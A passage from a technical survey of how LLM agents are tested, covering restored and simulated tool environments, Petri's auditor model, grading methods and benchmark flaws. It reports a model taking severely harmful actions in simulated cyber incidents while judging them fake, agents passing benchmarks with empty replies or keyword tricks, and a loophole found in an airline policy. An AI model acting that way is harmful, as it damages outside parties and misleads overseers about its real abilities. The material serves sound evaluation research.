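A restored environment can answer calls that are not in the recording. The tester starts a fresh copy of the system, reruns the recorded calls to repeat their changes to the database, and lets the tested agent continue from there. A second lookup of order A then returns "cancelled". If the agent tries to pay a second refund, the copy processes or rejects it as the real shop's system would. Khatchadourian adds that the tester must reset the copy between attempts. Otherwise, the next attempt would begin with order A already cancelled.

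A restored environment has to match the original closely, and a simple check may not show whether it does. Gonuguntla rebuilt 708 programming environments by rerunning 11,702 recorded commands. The commands' return codes, which signal success or failure, matched 99.99% of the time and differed in only one environment. But matching return codes don't guarantee that the commands wrote the same files.

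Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, made a much stricter comparison. They used AppWorld, a test environment where agents write Python code to operate simulated apps such as a phone, a music service and a payment service. From 147 old runs by a GPT-4o agent, they took all 71 that had failed and ran the recorded code again in fresh copies of AppWorld. No model took part in the reruns, so any difference had to come from the environment.

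A rerun counted as a full reproduction if it printed the same text as the original, made the same changes to the database and got the same verdict from AppWorld's grader. It had to do this twice, in separate processes. Liu and Lu first used the declared settings, which included a seed, the starting value for the random number generator. They then reset the generator to that seed before every step:

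| What had to match | Runs reproduced with declared settings | Runs reproduced with a reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final database and verdict are unknown. The gap between the two methods shrinks from 26 runs to 4 when the printed text doesn't have to match. Most of the gap came from login tokens, the strings that prove a user has logged in. AppWorld gives each token a partly random expiry time, and under the declared settings 25 runs printed a different expiry from the original. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code, 24 of these 25 runs ended with the right database and verdict.

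It would therefore be wrong to say the declared settings failed to rebuild 29 environments. But ignoring the printed text is unsafe with a live agent, which reads that text and may act on it. If the agent's history contains a token that the new copy of the environment never issued, its next request may fail for a reason unrelated to its decisions.

The four remaining runs had real differences in the phone app's database, although their printed text and verdicts matched. The grader may still have been right about them, because it checks whether the agent did the task, and these runs failed either way. But an agent that continued from one of these copies might use data that the grader never examined.

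Even a copy that passes every check can differ from the original. In one run with 65 steps, both methods reproduced the text, database changes and verdict, and their databases held identical rows. Liu and Lu then made an extra call in each copy to request a password reset code. The responses were identical, but the databases now held different codes because the copies had reached different points in their sequences of random numbers. When Liu and Lu set both random number generators to the same value just before the call, the difference disappeared.

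Both codes can be valid, so the difference is harmless on its own. It would matter if the tester combined the restored database with a recorded email that contained the old code. A correct agent would enter that code, and the app would reject it.

Resetting the generator can also change what an agent is able to do. The same run logs in 20 times, and it received 20 different tokens under the declared settings but the same token every time when Liu and Lu kept resetting the generator. They added a short program that logged out with the latest token and then tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked under the declared settings. With the resets, the two tokens were identical, so logging out had cancelled the token the program then tried to use, and AppWorld rejected the request. The list of cancelled tokens was in memory, outside the database that the earlier checks had compared.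 Although resetting the generator before every step reproduced more of the old runs, Liu and Lu do not recommend it as a general rule.

The comparison also depends on when the database is exported. When Liu and Lu exported it after the grader had run, the number of full reproductions with resets fell from 68 to 58, because the grader had redirected the export to a different copy of the data. Saving the database before grading avoids this.

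These results come from one old version of AppWorld and one old model. A small check on 12 cases from BFCL, a benchmark with executable tools, found no mismatches, so the problem may be rarer in simpler environments. Liu and Lu ran no new agents, so they can't tell how often a hidden difference would change an agent's grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose that testers report how closely a restored run matches the live one before interpreting the result. For an agent that pays refunds, the comparison should include anything that could affect a later payment, even if the grader doesn't check it.

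### Replies written by a language model

Many systems are hard to copy. The shop's tester, for example, may not have the code for the courier's tracking service or the customer's bank. A language model can instead write a plausible result from the tool's description, the arguments and the session so far. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024) used a language model this way to look for dangerous actions without building every tool or risking real damage.

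StableToolBench, from the same year, aimed to stop benchmark scores from shifting when the web services behind the tools changed or disappeared. It stored real responses and had a model write the missing ones. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) used a later version to run agents built on GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models. That experiment allowed only calls that read data, so no agent could make a stored result out of date.

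Language models that simulate tools often get the tools' rules wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones, starting both from the same state. A plain language model scored 53.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both accepting bad calls and rejecting good ones. It often rejected valid calls by inventing restrictions, and it returned generic errors instead of the real tool's specific ones. In the refund example, it might refuse to cancel order A because the shop "requires a manager's approval". The agent would pass this on to the customer, and the grader would find order A still open. *MCP-Persona*'s own simulated tools use ordinary code, and their responses were much closer to the real tools'.

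Giving the model a record of the current state helps. Chuang and colleagues built a tool simulator that reads a state updated by another model, and they found invented tool results at a rate of 1.33%. The rate rose to 3.61% when a weaker model tracked the state, and it also rose when they removed facts from the scenario. Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 50 state updates correct. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, the state would have about an even chance of being fully correct after eight updates, since 0.92^8 is about 0.51. Many errors would concern details that no later call uses, but the simulator would base later results on the others.

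Errors of this kind can lower an agent's grade. *Gecko* (2026) measured how well a language-model judge recognised successful runs. The judge identified 96.7% of them when real tools had supplied the results and 91.3% when a model had written them. It recognised failed runs equally well either way. The simulated results therefore caused the judge to miss about one additional success in twenty, which matters little for quick feedback during development but a good deal when two agents' scores are close.

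### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues needed tool results to extend their forecasts from chat to agents. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions recorded with OpenAI employees, for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the recorded sessions, but GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the tool results.

The tool simulator had four aids:

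- It could read the original session. If the new agent made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including a failed connection.
- It had the project's code in an isolated container, as it stood at that point in the session, with files that the user had not yet saved to the project's history. It could run commands there and return the real output.
- It could search a database of calls and results from other sessions to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
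- It had read-only access to network services, so it could find out what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

When the new agent takes a different path, the original session helps less, and a plain recording has no results for the new tool calls. The container can still run new commands. Much of what Williams and colleagues call tool simulation is therefore real execution, with a language model deciding when to use it and writing the results it can't supply.

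To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

A simple model shows how large this change is. Suppose the judge always recognises a share d of the simulated sessions and guesses on the rest. It then picks the simulated version at a rate of

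(1 − d) / 2

A rate of 11.6% means the judge recognised about 77% of the simulations, and a rate of 49.5% means it recognised about 1%. The starting rate of 11.6% shows that the judge could detect poor simulations, since a judge that always guessed would have scored about 50% in both conditions.

However, Williams and colleagues tuned the simulator and the judge together. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's prompt to fool the judge more often and the judge's prompt to catch the simulator more often. This made the test harder than it would have been with a fixed judge, but it also let the simulator adapt to one judge's weaknesses. The simulator and judge also use the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes. The 49.5% shows that this judge could not tell the sessions apart. A new judge built on another model, or an engineer who knows the project, might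 still find signs that this one missed. Testing such a judge or engineer on sessions not used in the tuning would measure realism better.

A convincing result can also be false. In the refund example, a false "pending" from the lookup looks exactly like a real one, and a judge that misses the earlier cancellation would accept it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) more directly tests models that simulate environments. In 400 samples from 167 environments, it gives a model a state and an action, then checks the predicted result against a program's answer. That check would catch the stale "pending", but it needs an environment with working code.

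For forecasting, it matters more whether the tested agent misbehaves as often with simulated tools as with real ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo the final turns of its own recorded sessions with simulated tools, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original sessions. This is better evidence than the judge's guesses, because a simulator could fool the judge and still change how the agent behaves. The result applies to coding sessions with the code restored. A shop that has only written descriptions of its tools is closer to the condition in which the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time.

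### One model as both user and tools

Petri, Anthropic's safety-testing tool, gives a single model an even larger role. Meridian Labs develops the current version, described in its *Inspect Petri*, with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. This model, called the auditor, receives a short description of a situation to explore. It invents the user, writes the tested model's instructions and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns by default. Another model then scores the transcript on up to 38 dimensions, such as flattery or concerning behaviour.

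The auditor also supplies the tools. According to Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools*, each of the tested model's tools has a name, a description and a list of arguments, but no working code. When the tested model calls a tool, Petri passes the call to the auditor, which by default makes up the result. A tester can therefore give an agent simulated company email and payment systems within minutes and explore a situation that would otherwise take weeks to build.

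The same arrangement makes Petri less suitable for measuring how often a fault occurs. The auditor has access to both the user's goals and the tool results, whereas Yao and colleagues deliberately keep tool results from their simulated customer. A customer played by the auditor might therefore mention a refund that only the shop's database shows. The auditor can also rewind the conversation when the tested model resists, and try something else. This helps to find weaknesses, but ordinary users can't undo an agent's refusal. Petri's filter for unrealistic messages is off by default.

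Anthropic used a more elaborate internal version of this software to recreate the cybersecurity incidents with a simulated internet. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor was trying to provoke such actions. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. The simulation protected outside companies, but the results don't show whether the newer models would act the same way if they believed the systems were real.

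Testers can make Petri's tools more consistent by having the auditor call real code, such as a small database. If an agent pays a second refund after the auditor invented the order status, the tester can rerun the situation with a working copy of the order records. If the agent then sees that the order is marked "cancelled" and explains the first refund, the invented status probably caused the second payment. If it still pays twice, the tester has found a fault in the agent.

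## Grading end states, tool calls or whole transcripts

A finished session can pass under one grading method and fail under another. Two versions of the refund session illustrate this. In the faulty version, the agent answers "Where is my refund?" by paying another $40, then tells the customer, "I have refunded $40 to your card." In the careful version, the agent looks up order A again, sees that it is cancelled, and explains when the original $40 should arrive.

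A good grader fails the faulty session and passes the careful one. The test also has a reference solution, in which the agent looks up order A, cancels it, looks up order B, and answers the last question from the history. The careful session differs from this solution by one harmless lookup.

### Comparing the final database

τ-bench grades a session by what it leaves behind. For each task, an annotator lists the write calls that a correct agent would make, and running them on a fresh copy of the database produces the goal state. Yao and colleagues then multiply two scores, each of which is 0 or 1:

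r = r_action × r_output

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, which a program checks by searching for exact strings. For Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, the only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64", the amounts she could save in two different ways.

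In the refund example, the reference solution changes the database only once, to cancel order A. Suppose the required information is the string "40". The faulty agent's message contains it, so r_output is 1. But the database shows $80 of refunds and the goal state shows $40, so r_action is 0 and the session fails. The careful session passes because a lookup doesn't change the database.

This method accepts any route to the right result, including one the annotator never thought of. It works only if the database holds the relevant facts. If the shop's test database recorded the status of each order but not the payments, both sessions would end with order A "cancelled" and pass. The method also doesn't check how the agent got there, including whether it asked for confirmation. Yao and colleagues defend the method as fast and faithful, and tests graded this way were already hard enough for the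 models of 2024.

### Matching tool calls

Another approach compares the agent's calls with those in the reference solution. Testers do this in several ways:

- **Exact match:** the agent makes the same calls in the same order, with nothing added. This fails the faulty session, but it also fails the careful one because of the extra lookup.
- **In order:** the reference calls all appear in the right order, and the agent may make others in between. The careful session passes. So does the faulty one, because the second refund counts as just another extra call.
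- **As a set:** the grader collects the distinct calls, ignores order and repetition, and requires the two collections to be the same. The second refund is a new call, so the faulty session fails. The repeated lookup of order A adds nothing to the set, so the careful session passes.

The set comparison gets both sessions right partly by luck. It would fail an agent that looked up the customer's account, which is equally harmless but not in the reference. In a shop where cancelling does not trigger a refund, the reference would contain one `issue_refund` call, and an agent that made the same call twice would still pass because a set ignores duplicates.

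A grader that compares only the agent's write calls with those in the reference, counting repeats, ignores all lookups and detects every extra payment. It still fails an agent that reaches the same result through different writes, for example by changing two items in separate calls when the reference changes them in one.

Tool-call arguments are also hard to compare. The cancellation in the example takes a reason, and an exact comparison would reject "customer no longer needs it" if the reference has "no longer needed". *CONFETTI* gives partial credit for text that is close in meaning. A tester can also list several acceptable values, or leave the wording of free text out of the comparison.

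### Checking the state after every turn

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark that began with single calls. The benchmark compares calls as trees, much as *CONFETTI* does, so it can grade calls to thousands of functions without running them. Its multi-turn part takes the user's messages from a script but runs the agent's calls on working code.

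In the current version, this part has 800 tasks over eight sets of tools, according to *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026). There are four types: ordinary tasks, tasks with a missing function, tasks where the user leaves out a needed value, and tasks with a very long context.

The grader applies two checks at the end of each turn, and the agent has to pass both in every turn:

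- It compares the state of the system with the state that the reference calls would have produced by then. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, calls this state-based evaluation.
- It checks the agent's path, which LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* lists alongside the state check. The results that the reference calls return must be among the results the agent received. Extra results do no harm.

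Comparing states can't show whether the agent read anything, so the test also includes the path check. In turn 2, the customer asks about order B. An agent that guesses "delivered" without looking up the order leaves the database in the same state as a careful agent would, but it fails the path check because the lookup's result never appeared.

Both refund sessions get the right verdict. The faulty one matches the reference after turns 1 and 2 and differs from it in turn 3, so the grader also shows where the fault occurred. Neither check covers what the agent writes to the user, so an agent that looked up order B and then told the customer the order was lost would pass.

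Like other scripted tests, the per-turn check also penalizes pauses that the script's author didn't plan. For example, an agent that asks for confirmation before it cancels order A fails at the end of turn 1. The tasks with missing values partly address this weakness, since the agent should wait until the script supplies the value, but they cover only planned pauses.

### Required and forbidden events

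Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, grade a session by key events along the way. Milestones are events that must happen, and minefields are events that must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. The settings database shows cellular service switched on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
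3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a text to the right number, with roughly the right wording.

The arrows of "must come before" between milestones form a directed acyclic graph, which means that they never lead back to where they started. The grader looks for the best way to match the milestones to moments in the session without breaking the required order. Each match gets a similarity from 0 to 1. With m milestones, the score is

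score = (highest possible average of the m similarities) × (1 if no minefield event occurred, otherwise 0)

The grader gives partial credit for similarity on some fields and requires an exact match on others. It takes the geometric mean of the field scores within each milestone, so a zero on any field makes the milestone's score zero. For example, a perfectly worded text sent to the wrong number scores zero on milestone 4.

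Minefields mostly cover tasks that the agent can't complete. In one such task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. Any call to the function that calculates time differences must use an invented value, so it sets the score to zero.

For the refund session, a tester might choose three milestones: order A is cancelled, the agent looks up order B, and the agent tells the customer when the original refund will arrive. The minefield would be any call to `issue_refund` for order A. The careful session scores 1 and the faulty one scores 0.

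Without the minefield, the faulty session would still reach two of the three milestones and score at least 0.67. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory* counts a *ToolSandbox* scenario as a success when the score exceeds 0.55, so the double refund would pass. An average shows how far an agent got, but it is a poor basis for a pass-or-fail verdict when one step matters much more than the others.

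A minefield also catches only the errors its author foresaw. An agent that sent the second $40 as store credit, through another tool, would not trigger this one. Lu and colleagues offer a broader check, a milestone that requires a certain database to stay unchanged between two events. Applied to the payment records after the cancellation, it would detect an extra payment however it was made.

The main drawback is how much work the tests take to write. One expert wrote each scenario, another tested it by playing the agent, and they then ran at least four rounds of tests with models. Lu and colleagues say that writing milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many attempts, which makes the method hard to scale. τ-bench's grader compares databases, and the agent can make any lookups in any order, so they are wrong to criticise it for requiring one predetermined sequence of actions.

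### Having a model read the transcript

Some qualities of an agent's work don't show up in a database. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test includes a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language-model judge uses to assess whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answers on the shop's policy. A judge can grade free-form answers that no program could check, but it costs more than code, may give different verdicts from run to run, and needs checking against human graders.

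*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to grade everything, including tool calls. Its framework, TED, turns each goal within a task into a short grading note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge reads the transcript and assesses one note at a time, repeating each assessment several times and taking the majority verdict. The agent's progress is the share of notes it satisfied, and in the strict version a session passes only if the agent satisfies every note. Testers don't need access to the database, so they can use the same grader for many different products.

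Chong and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with a human rater by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong*, Shourya, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two groups of people check whether invented conversations matched their descriptions. The groups agreed 80.7% of the time, but κ, the corrected figure, was only 0.385. Most of the conversations did match, so two groups that usually answered yes would have agreed about 69% of the time by chance.

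For TED's judge, κ ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across four agents and two benchmarks. These are good figures, but each was calculated from only 27 to 42 notes from about ten sessions. The human rater could mark a note as ambiguous, and Chong and colleagues counted every ambiguous note as agreement with the judge, which can only raise κ.

TED took its notes for *ToolSandbox* from the milestones and left out the minefields. If the notes covered only the cancellation and the lookup of order B, a session with the double refund would pass. The method allows a note such as "Agent should not issue another refund on order A", and anyone testing payments should write one.

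The framework also has a measure that rewards early progress, which can favour hasty agents. In a task about finding a reminder, GPT-5 asked clarifying questions before it used its tools, while the much weaker Mistral Nemo used its tools first and asked afterwards. Both had made the same progress by the end, but GPT-5 scored 0.61 on this measure and Mistral Nemo scored 0.88. Chong and colleagues provide another measure for tasks where early progress doesn't matter. That measure is a better fit for an agent that moves money, because such an agent should often ask before it acts.

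### Inferring the end state from the transcript

Proxy-state evaluation is meant to provide the benefits of an end-state check without a database. Chuang and colleagues use a model to infer the state from the session, counting a write only if the tool reported success. The model rereads the whole session after each tool call, so an early mistake in its record need not carry over to later steps. At the end, a judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the expected ones and decides whether the agent reached the goal, the agent failed, or the simulated user caused the failure.

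For the faulty session, the inferred state should show two refunds of $40, and the judge should fail the session. The model might mistake the second payment for a mention of the first and record $40 in total, which can't happen with an ordinary database.

The paper's summary reports more than 90% agreement between the judge and people. For the detailed results, two experts checked 50 conversations. 82.7% of the time, the judge and both experts agreed on whether the agent had reached the goal. They agreed 94.7% of the time on each of two easier questions, whether the simulated tools made things up and whether the simulated user did. The headline number may come from the average of the three figures, 90.7%, but only the 82.7% figure bears on the agent's score. That figure falls whenever the two experts disagree with each other, so the judge may well have agreed with each of them more often.

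The choice of judge affects scores more than rankings. When Chuang and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro but kept GPT-5 running the simulation, all five agents scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower, and their order stayed the same. A tester can therefore compare two agents under one judge with some confidence, but the outcome of a rule such as "release the agent if it passes 80%" would depend heavily on the judge.

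### The two refund sessions compared

The table gives each method's verdict on the two sessions:

| Method | Faulty session (should fail) | Careful session (should pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole final database | Fails | Passes |
| Final order status only | Passes (wrong) | Passes |
| Exact sequence of calls | Fails | Fails (wrong) |
| Reference calls in order, extras allowed | Passes (wrong) | Passes |
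| Set of distinct calls | Fails | Passes |
| State and tool results after each turn | Fails | Passes |
| Milestones only, success above 0.55 | Passes (wrong) | Passes |
| Milestones with a minefield for a second refund | Fails | Passes |
| Grading notes on the cancellation and lookup only | Passes (wrong) | Passes |
| Inferred final state | Fails, if the model counts both refunds | Passes |

Most of the wrong verdicts come from checking that the right things happened without checking that nothing else did. Matching the exact sequence has the opposite problem, because it treats any extra action as a fault. All but one of the methods that grade both sessions correctly either distinguish writes from reads or, like the minefield, specify the harmful action. The exception is comparing the set of distinct calls, which works only because the extra lookup happens to repeat an earlier one.

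### Passing without doing the work

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had graders that could be wrong about whether the agent had done the task. Seven, not all the same ones, had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or couldn't pass even with it.

In 38% of τ-bench's original airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should end unchanged. An agent that returns empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks. It scored 38% in the airline domain, higher than the roughly 35% that Yao and colleagues reported for a GPT-4o agent.

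Repeating the tasks makes this worse, because the empty agent passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^k stays at 38% however large k is, while a real agent's score falls as k grows. High scores can also mislead. If an agent passes 40 of the 50 airline tasks (80%), including all 19 that require no change, it has passed only 21 of the other 31 (68%).

The string check also let an agent pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by printing the entire database, which contained the required text.

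A test should include forbidden requests, because a real agent may give in to an insistent customer when it ought to refuse. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting simple baselines, such as the score of an agent that does nothing, next to the main results. A tester can also report the refusal tasks separately and require the agent to tell the customer why it can't help.

Other kinds of grader can also reward agents for doing little or nothing. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". In *ToolSandbox*, Mistral 7B scored 76.8 out of 100 on the tasks with a missing tool, the best of any model, although its overall average was 29.8. It seldom called tools, so it seldom triggered a minefield, an event that the test forbids. Lu and colleagues consider the high score a side effect of this rather than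 a strength.

Audits can lead to repairs. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and measures the delay. The grader for this attack only searched the database log for the command `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. Zhu and colleagues found that this error had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, and they corrected it. Audits also led to corrected tasks in τ³-bench.

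### Failing with a better answer

Graders can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer still got a better result than the expected solution would have given her. Policy writers can easily create such loopholes by accident. For example, a policy might forbid changes to the cheapest tickets but allow upgrades, so a customer could upgrade first and then change her flight.

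The agent had only the written policy to go on. If that policy permits the action, the test's author has either listed too few correct results or written a policy that doesn't match what the airline wants. In the second case one can defend the grader, since the airline may not want its agent to look for ways around its rules, and a solution that is better for the customer may cost the company money.

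In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend fixing the first of these problems by including every state that a successful agent could reach. Testers find the missing states by reading through failed attempts. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and keeping a reference solution that passes every grader. It also says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. This test would miss the loophole if an agent found it only occasionally, because the resulting failures would look like any others.

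The tester has to decide on the correction before seeing which agents it helps, or at least regrade every agent afterwards. If the tester rechecks only a favoured model's failures, that alone will raise its score.

### Satisfied users and wrong agents

A transcript can look fine because the customer is happy. In the refund example, she may well reply "Great, thanks!" when told of a second payment. Shourya and colleagues built TRACE, a benchmark of 566 conversations that includes many such cases. Language models wrote the conversations, including the tool results, from descriptions of 26 situations. In one of these situations, the agent says it has sent an email that is actually stuck.

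They tested several graders on the cases in which the user is satisfied but the agent is wrong:

- SPUR, which judges a conversation by signs of the user's satisfaction, caught 2% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and none with GPT-4.1.
- SCOPE, their own extension of it, adds criteria about tool use and the agent's conduct, and lets one critical error decide the verdict. It caught 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4.1, the paper gives 42% in one table and 0% in another, so that figure is unreliable.
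- A reward model, which a developer trains to predict what people will prefer, caught 70%. It was less accurate than SCOPE on the easier conversations, at 86% compared with 93%.

SPUR, the satisfaction-based grader, was right about 67–69% of all conversations, but 68% of the conversations in TRACE are bad, so a grader that failed every conversation without reading it would do about as well. The conversations are synthetic and judges have improved since these models came out, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between SPUR and the other graders. A customer's thanks is poor evidence that the agent did its job.

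Even a judge that read transcripts perfectly would miss some of these errors. Shourya and colleagues describe cases in which a tool reports success but has not done what the user asked. If a reminder tool returns "Success" but no reminder exists, the transcript is identical to that of a good session. They conclude that grading such cases requires a separate record of the state of the world. Chong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for TED. In both cases, a database check supplies the information the judge lacks. The judge is still needed to catch false statements to the customer, since these may leave every record correct.

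### Finding the turn that caused the failure

A developer can learn little from a failed session until someone finds the turn that went wrong. This is hard because one mistake can make every later turn look bad. In one of Chong and colleagues' airline sessions, the agent invented a total price of $2,613, which was higher than the real one. As a result, it never made the booking, and three further errors followed. A developer who counted the failed notes might conclude that the agent had four separate problems, but correcting the price might fix all of them.

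The simplest rule is to blame the first turn after which the state differs from the reference. The per-turn checks in BFCL identify that turn directly, and for the double refund it is turn 3. Later differences are much weaker evidence of a new mistake. If an agent cancels the wrong order in turn 1 and then handles turn 2 perfectly, the database is still wrong after turn 2.

Turn 2 in that example is no longer marked wrong if the grader compares what each turn changed instead of the whole state. This method does not help when a later decision follows sensibly from an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a flight costs $2,613 is right not to book it for a customer with a lower limit. The tester can replay the later turn with a correct history, as *CONFETTI* does for every call, to find out whether the agent would have gone wrong anyway.

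The first difference may also be harmless, or the agent may be about to repair it. A more direct test is to restart the session from saved copies and see how its prospects change. Let V(t) be the share of runs that succeed when the same agent restarts just before turn t. The blame for turn t is then

blame(t) = V(t) − V(t + 1)

where V(t + 1) comes from restarts that keep the agent's original actions in turn t. Suppose the airline agent succeeds in 80% of restarts from before it invents the price, 10% from just after, and 5% from after it fails to book. The invented price accounts for 70 of the 75 points lost, and the missing booking for 5. The amounts add up to the total loss, so the method doesn't count an inherited error twice.

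These estimates take many runs. With 20 restarts at each point, the standard error of each success rate can be as high as 11 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be chance. To save runs, the tester can restart from the middle of the session first and then search only the half in which the success rate drops sharply. The result also depends on how well the agent recovers. If it usually notices a double refund and reverses it, the method will assign little blame to the payment, although the shop may not want its agent to make such payments at all. A minefield is stricter, since a forbidden event sets the score to zero whatever happens next.

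Sometimes the simulated user is at fault. Chuang and colleagues' judge attributed 3.55% of sessions to user error when the simulated user was clear and efficient, 5.14% when it was confused and 5.50% when it was ambiguous. A grader with only two verdicts would have attributed all of these errors to the agent.

Language models can speed up the search by labelling the errors in each transcript. When people checked TED's labels against their own, they disagreed on 6% to 23% of the notes, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The labels are accurate enough to suggest where to look, but a developer should still read the session or restart it before changing the agent because of one label.

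### Combining graders

Since each method misses something, many testers use several. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test combines a check of the final records, a list of required tool calls, a rubric for the conversation and a limit of ten turns. The tester then has to decide how to combine the results. Anthropic describes three options: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a mixture of the two.

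A weighted total can hide a serious fault. Suppose four graders have equal weight and a session needs 70% to pass. In the faulty refund session, the agent was polite and quick and made all the required calls, so the session fails only the database check and passes with a score of 75%.

Requiring every grader to pass a session avoids this but makes false failures more common. If each of four graders wrongly fails 3% of good sessions, and they err independently, a perfect agent passes only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The figure would be lower if one of the four were a noisy judge.

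A mixture of grading methods suits the refund agent better. The tester can require the payment records to match, because code checks this reliably and an error costs money. The tester can also fail any session with an unauthorised write, such as cancelling an order without asking. The judge can then grade whether the agent explained the refund correctly, and a person can read the sessions where the judge and the database check disagree. The tester can record the number of lookups as a measure of efficiency without setting a pass mark, so that the careful agent isn't penalised for checking order A again.

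## Whether a borrowed history changes the verdict

Suppose the shop's tester replays the double-refund session on a new agent, and the agent pays twice in 20% of runs. In the recording, the old agent cancelled order A without mentioning the money. When the new agent handles the whole session itself, it tells the customer in 90% of sessions that her $40 is on its way, and it pays again in only 1% of those sessions. Its true rate of double refunds is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. The replay correctly measured what the new agent does with the old agent's history, but the new agent would rarely have produced such a history itself.

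The error can also be an underestimate. If the old agent had mentioned the refund and the new one seldom did, the replay would show a rate of about 1% and miss most of the double refunds. A borrowed history is a prefix whose agent messages and actions came from another model or a person. The dispute over frozen and live testing is mainly about how much such histories distort the results.

### Distribution shift

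Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast this mismatch can grow over a conversation. The paper is about training, but much of its mathematics also applies to testing.

Their mismatch measure, Δ(t), compares how likely each possible history is by turn t in the tested agent's own sessions and in the recordings. It is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, so it is 0 if the probabilities all match and 2 if no history occurs in both. The refund example has two relevant histories, with and without the message about the $40, so Δ is |0.9 − 0| + |0.1 − 1| = 1.8.

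For a pass-or-fail grade on the next action, a borrowed history can change the measured rate by at most half of Δ(t), or 90 percentage points here. The actual error was 17 points, because the agent's behaviour differed by only 19 points between the two histories. A large mismatch between histories causes little error if the agent acts much the same with either one.

The second quantity, ε(t), measures how differently the two agents act when they have the same recorded history. Each turn can add at most that much to the mismatch:

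Δ(t) ≤ ε(0) + ε(1) + … + ε(t − 1)

Over a session of H turns, with a reward of at most R per turn, the gap between the two agents' total rewards is then at most

R × [H × ε(0) + (H − 1) × ε(1) + … + 1 × ε(H − 1)]

Early differences have the largest weights because they affect every later turn. If ε is the same at every turn, the bracket equals ε × H(H + 1)/2, which is 55ε for 10 turns and 210ε for 20, so doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the worst case.

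Wang, Yuan and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor that makes a small slip in its first turn. A real pupil objects or gets confused, but recordings of expert tutoring contain no such moment, so a model trained only on them never practises recovering. A model tested only on them never has to recover either. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem for evaluation and describes estimating a new agent's performance directly from another agent's recorded sessions as "severely biased". Fixed-prefix replay is less crude, since the new agent at least produces the final step.

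These formulas give upper limits on the error, so they can't show how large it usually is. They also give no reason to prefer live testing, because Wang, Yuan and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a simulated user that responds differently from a real one. Their training experiments show that a poor simulated user can do more harm than a borrowed history. Live practice with an ordinary simulated user raised a small model's accuracy in maths conversations from 85.0% to 89.3%, but lowered its score on document editing from 33.8 to 26.1. After they trained the simulated user on recorded conversations, live practice beat fixed histories on both tasks, though only slightly on editing.

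### Correct turns that the agent did not write

In *CONFETTI*, a linguist wrote the agent's side of each conversation, so the history is always right. The model can copy earlier calls, which show how to format a date or which lookup has to come before a request. Alkhouli and colleagues suspect this happened with Llama 3.1 405B, which seemed to do better in longer conversations. But only 25 examples came from conversations with more than ten user turns, so the improvement may instead be due to chance.

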